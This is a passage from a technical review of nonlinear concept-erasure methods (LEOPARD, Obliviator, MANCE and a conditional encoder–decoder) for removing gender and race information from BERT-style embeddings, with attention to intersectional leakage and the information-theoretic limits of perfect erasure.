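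The loss adds up the discrepancies between all pairs of classes, so LEOPARD accepts labels with more than two values. In a test on word vectors with three gender classes (male-biased, female-biased and neutral), a neural probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 36.3%, where chance is 33.3%. The correlation of the vectors with human ratings of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, the result depended on how many dimensions LEOPARD kept:

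| Dimensions kept, out of 768 | Gender accuracy (majority 53.5%) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (unedited) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* proposes erasing several concepts at once by adding one loss per concept, but does not test this. With gender and race, this would be marginal erasure, and an exclusive-or pattern would contribute nothing to the loss. Using the product label instead would require no new mathematics, only a sum over the six pairs of cells, but the small cells would make the loss noisier. The biography experiments used batches of at least 8,192 people, and a batch of that size would contain about 655 Black women if they made up 8% of the population.

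Like INLP, LEOPARD might remove an interaction by accident. It kept 150 dimensions, and 150 random dimensions would preserve only about 20% of the squared length of any given direction. A fair test would therefore compare LEOPARD with a random projection onto 150 dimensions.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues trained their eraser, Obliviator, to make the vectors statistically independent of the attribute. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). LEACE uses the covariance between the vector and the label, while HSIC sums the squared strengths of covariances between nonlinear functions of both. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the vector and the label are independent.

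Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, a neural network transforms the vectors to lower their HSIC with the attribute while keeping their HSIC with the original vectors high. Then a matrix calculation reshapes the result to make useful information more prominent without making the attribute easier to detect. In the supervised version, both steps are also designed to preserve information about a task label such as profession.

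With frozen BERT vectors and no task labels, the best earlier method left gender predictable at 8 points above chance in the biographies, and race at 9 and 12 points above chance in two sets of tweets. Obliviator reduced prediction to near chance in all three datasets. Each experiment erased one binary attribute.

HSIC can handle labels of any kind, and the developer's choice of kernel for the label determines whether it detects an interaction. A kernel for the label says how similar two people's labels are. There are two natural choices for gender and race:

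- **Add the matches.** Give two people one point for the same gender and one for the same race. HSIC is then exactly the HSIC for gender plus the HSIC for race, which is marginal erasure. For the exclusive-or bit it is zero.
- **Multiply the matches.** Give two people one point only if both gender and race are the same. This is the product label, and HSIC detects the exclusive-or bit.

Developers who report erasing "gender and race" with HSIC should say which kernel they used for the labels, because the code for different kernels may differ by a single symbol.

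Obliviator greatly reduces profession accuracy for BERT. A later comparison, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), reports that profession accuracy fell from about 80% with the unedited vectors to about 56% once gender accuracy had fallen to around 56%, or to about 61% if Obliviator could use the profession labels. Simai and colleagues were comparing Obliviator with their own method, but Akbari and colleagues also report a clear trade-off, which was milder for newer language models. For vectors from the DeepSeek model, supervised Obliviator removed gender with little loss of profession accuracy.

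### MANCE

Avitan and colleagues tried to limit the damage by controlling how each vector moves. They assume that the vectors a model produces for real text lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that an edit which stays near this surface will disturb less of the other information. MANCE repeats the following steps:

1. Train a neural probe to predict the concept, and retrain it every eight rounds.
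2. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors and compute the main directions in which they vary.
3. Take the direction in which the probe is most sensitive, and keep only the part that lies along those directions.
4. Move the vector along what is left, by no more than a set fraction of its average distance to the neighbours.

MANCE+ begins with LEACE. MANCE++ begins with LEACE and the covariance projection described earlier.

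Each method had to keep the damage to another label, such as profession when erasing gender, within a limit. For each method, the table shows how far a new neural probe's accuracy was above the majority baseline, averaged over the combinations, out of 39, that the method could edit within that limit.

| Method | At most 1 point of damage | At most 5 points of damage |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 |
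| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 |

When erasing gender while preserving profession, MANCE++ reached chance in twelve of the thirteen models at the 5-point limit, and Obliviator did so in none. A variant that could move vectors in any direction left 10 points of leakage on average, so staying near the surface seems to help.

The value of 0.0 is probably too optimistic, because MANCE produces a series of edits and Avitan and colleagues reported the one with accuracy closest to chance on the test data. With 2,400 test examples, accuracy varies randomly by about one point, so picking the best of many edits tends to give a result near zero. Their two main tables also give different counts of the combinations Obliviator could edit within the 1-point limit, 13 in one and all 39 in the other.

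MANCE requires a binary label. Avitan and colleagues suggest training one probe per class for labels with more values, but don't test this. For gender and race, it would mean four probes, each separating one gender-race group from the rest. A gender probe and a race probe alone would leave an exclusive-or pattern untouched, since neither would have anything to detect. The method also doesn't guarantee complete erasure, because each edit is based only on information the current probe can detect.

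### The conditional encoder–decoder

Simai and colleagues combine HSIC with a different way of preserving information. An encoder turns the vector x into a code z, and a decoder then tries to reconstruct x from z and the person's label c. The training loss is

mean squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c).

The first term keeps all information except the label in the code, because the decoder receives the label separately and must get the rest from the code. The second term pushes information about the label out of the code. After training, the developer uses only the encoder, so they don't need labels for new people.

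The method's guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Simai and colleagues assume that each vector is determined by two independent factors, the label and everything else, and that both can be recovered exactly from the vector. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, no probe of any kind can predict the label from the code, and no other code that is independent of the label retains more information about the original vector. The theorem doesn't show that training will meet these two conditions.

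In practice, training came close. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, the method left gender accuracy at around 56% and, without using profession labels, kept profession accuracy at about 74%, 13 points higher than supervised Obliviator at the same level of erasure. These figures are from the best of five training runs for each method, measured using a probe with five hidden layers.

Simai and colleagues directly tested whether the code and the "race" label were independent in twenty separate samples of tweets. The test never detected dependence with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 of the 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of the 20 from the other. Some information therefore remains, but it takes thousands of examples to find. An audit of a small cell with a few hundred people might miss a similar leak.

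The encoder–decoder accepts labels with any number of values, but Simai and colleagues erased only binary gender or binary race on real data. In a simulation, they erased a four-valued label, and a neural probe's accuracy stayed at about 25%, even when the label depended on the information to be preserved. Only the coordinate related to the label became harder to recover. However, the four values were successive ranges of a single score, so the simulation did not test an interaction between two attributes.

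Applying the method to the product label would require the stronger assumption that everything else in the vector is independent of the combination of gender and race. But the design also helps when the developer uses separate penalties for gender and race, because a decoder that receives both labels can identify the person's cell and add the cell's average shift itself. The encoder then doesn't need to store the interaction, although nothing prevents it from doing so.

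### How much perfect erasure must remove

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information an eraser could keep if it removed a concept completely. Let X be the original vector, Z the erased one and A the label. If Z is independent of A, then

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

The right side is the entropy of the vector given the label, which is the average number of bits needed to identify the vector once its group is known. The result assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors and that no vector occurs in two groups. Perfect erasure is always possible if there are more distinct vectors than groups, which is true of any realistic text collection with four cells. But according to the paper, some datasets don't allow any eraser to reach the upper limit. An eraser can reach it only if the original vector can be recovered from the erased vector and the label, and the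 encoder–decoder is trained to make this recovery possible.

The limit applies to labels with any number of values, so it also covers the product label. If the 397,340 biographies are treated as the whole population and each has its own vector, identifying one takes 18.6 bits. Perfect erasure of gender could keep up to 17.6 bits if women and men were equally common. Perfect erasure of the product label could keep up to 16.6 bits if its four cells were equally large.

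The additional bit is the price of removing the interaction. The chain rule from earlier splits what any eraser keeps into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;G,R) + I(Z;X|G,R).

The first part is information about the person's cell. After perfect erasure of gender and race as separate labels, this part is entirely interaction leakage and is at most one bit. The second part is everything else, and its limit is the same whether the developer uses separate labels or the product label. The maximum loss from switching to the product label, in bits, therefore equals the leakage the developer wanted to remove.

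A few bits can still matter a great deal for a particular task. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator kept less sentiment information when race and sentiment were associated in the sample. In their most skewed example, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English, compared with 20% of the sad ones. They attribute the loss to a biased estimate of HSIC, but independence from race also limits accuracy. If the vectors are independent of race, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of tweets happy in both groups. When the two sentiments are equally common, the true shares are 80% and 20%, so the classifier is wrong for at least 30% of tweets on average. This limit applies to any eraser that achieves independence on data with this skew.

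The same reasoning shows when erasing the product label can reduce accuracy more than erasing gender and race separately. Suppose the four groups are of equal size, and 75% of Black women and white men have a certain occupation, compared with 25% of white women and Black men. Half of each gender and half of each race then have the occupation, so vectors that hide gender and race separately could still support a perfect classifier. If the vectors hid the product label, any classifier would have to answer "yes" equally often in all four groups, so it would be wrong for at least 25% of people. This limit would disappear if the occupation were equally common in all four groups.
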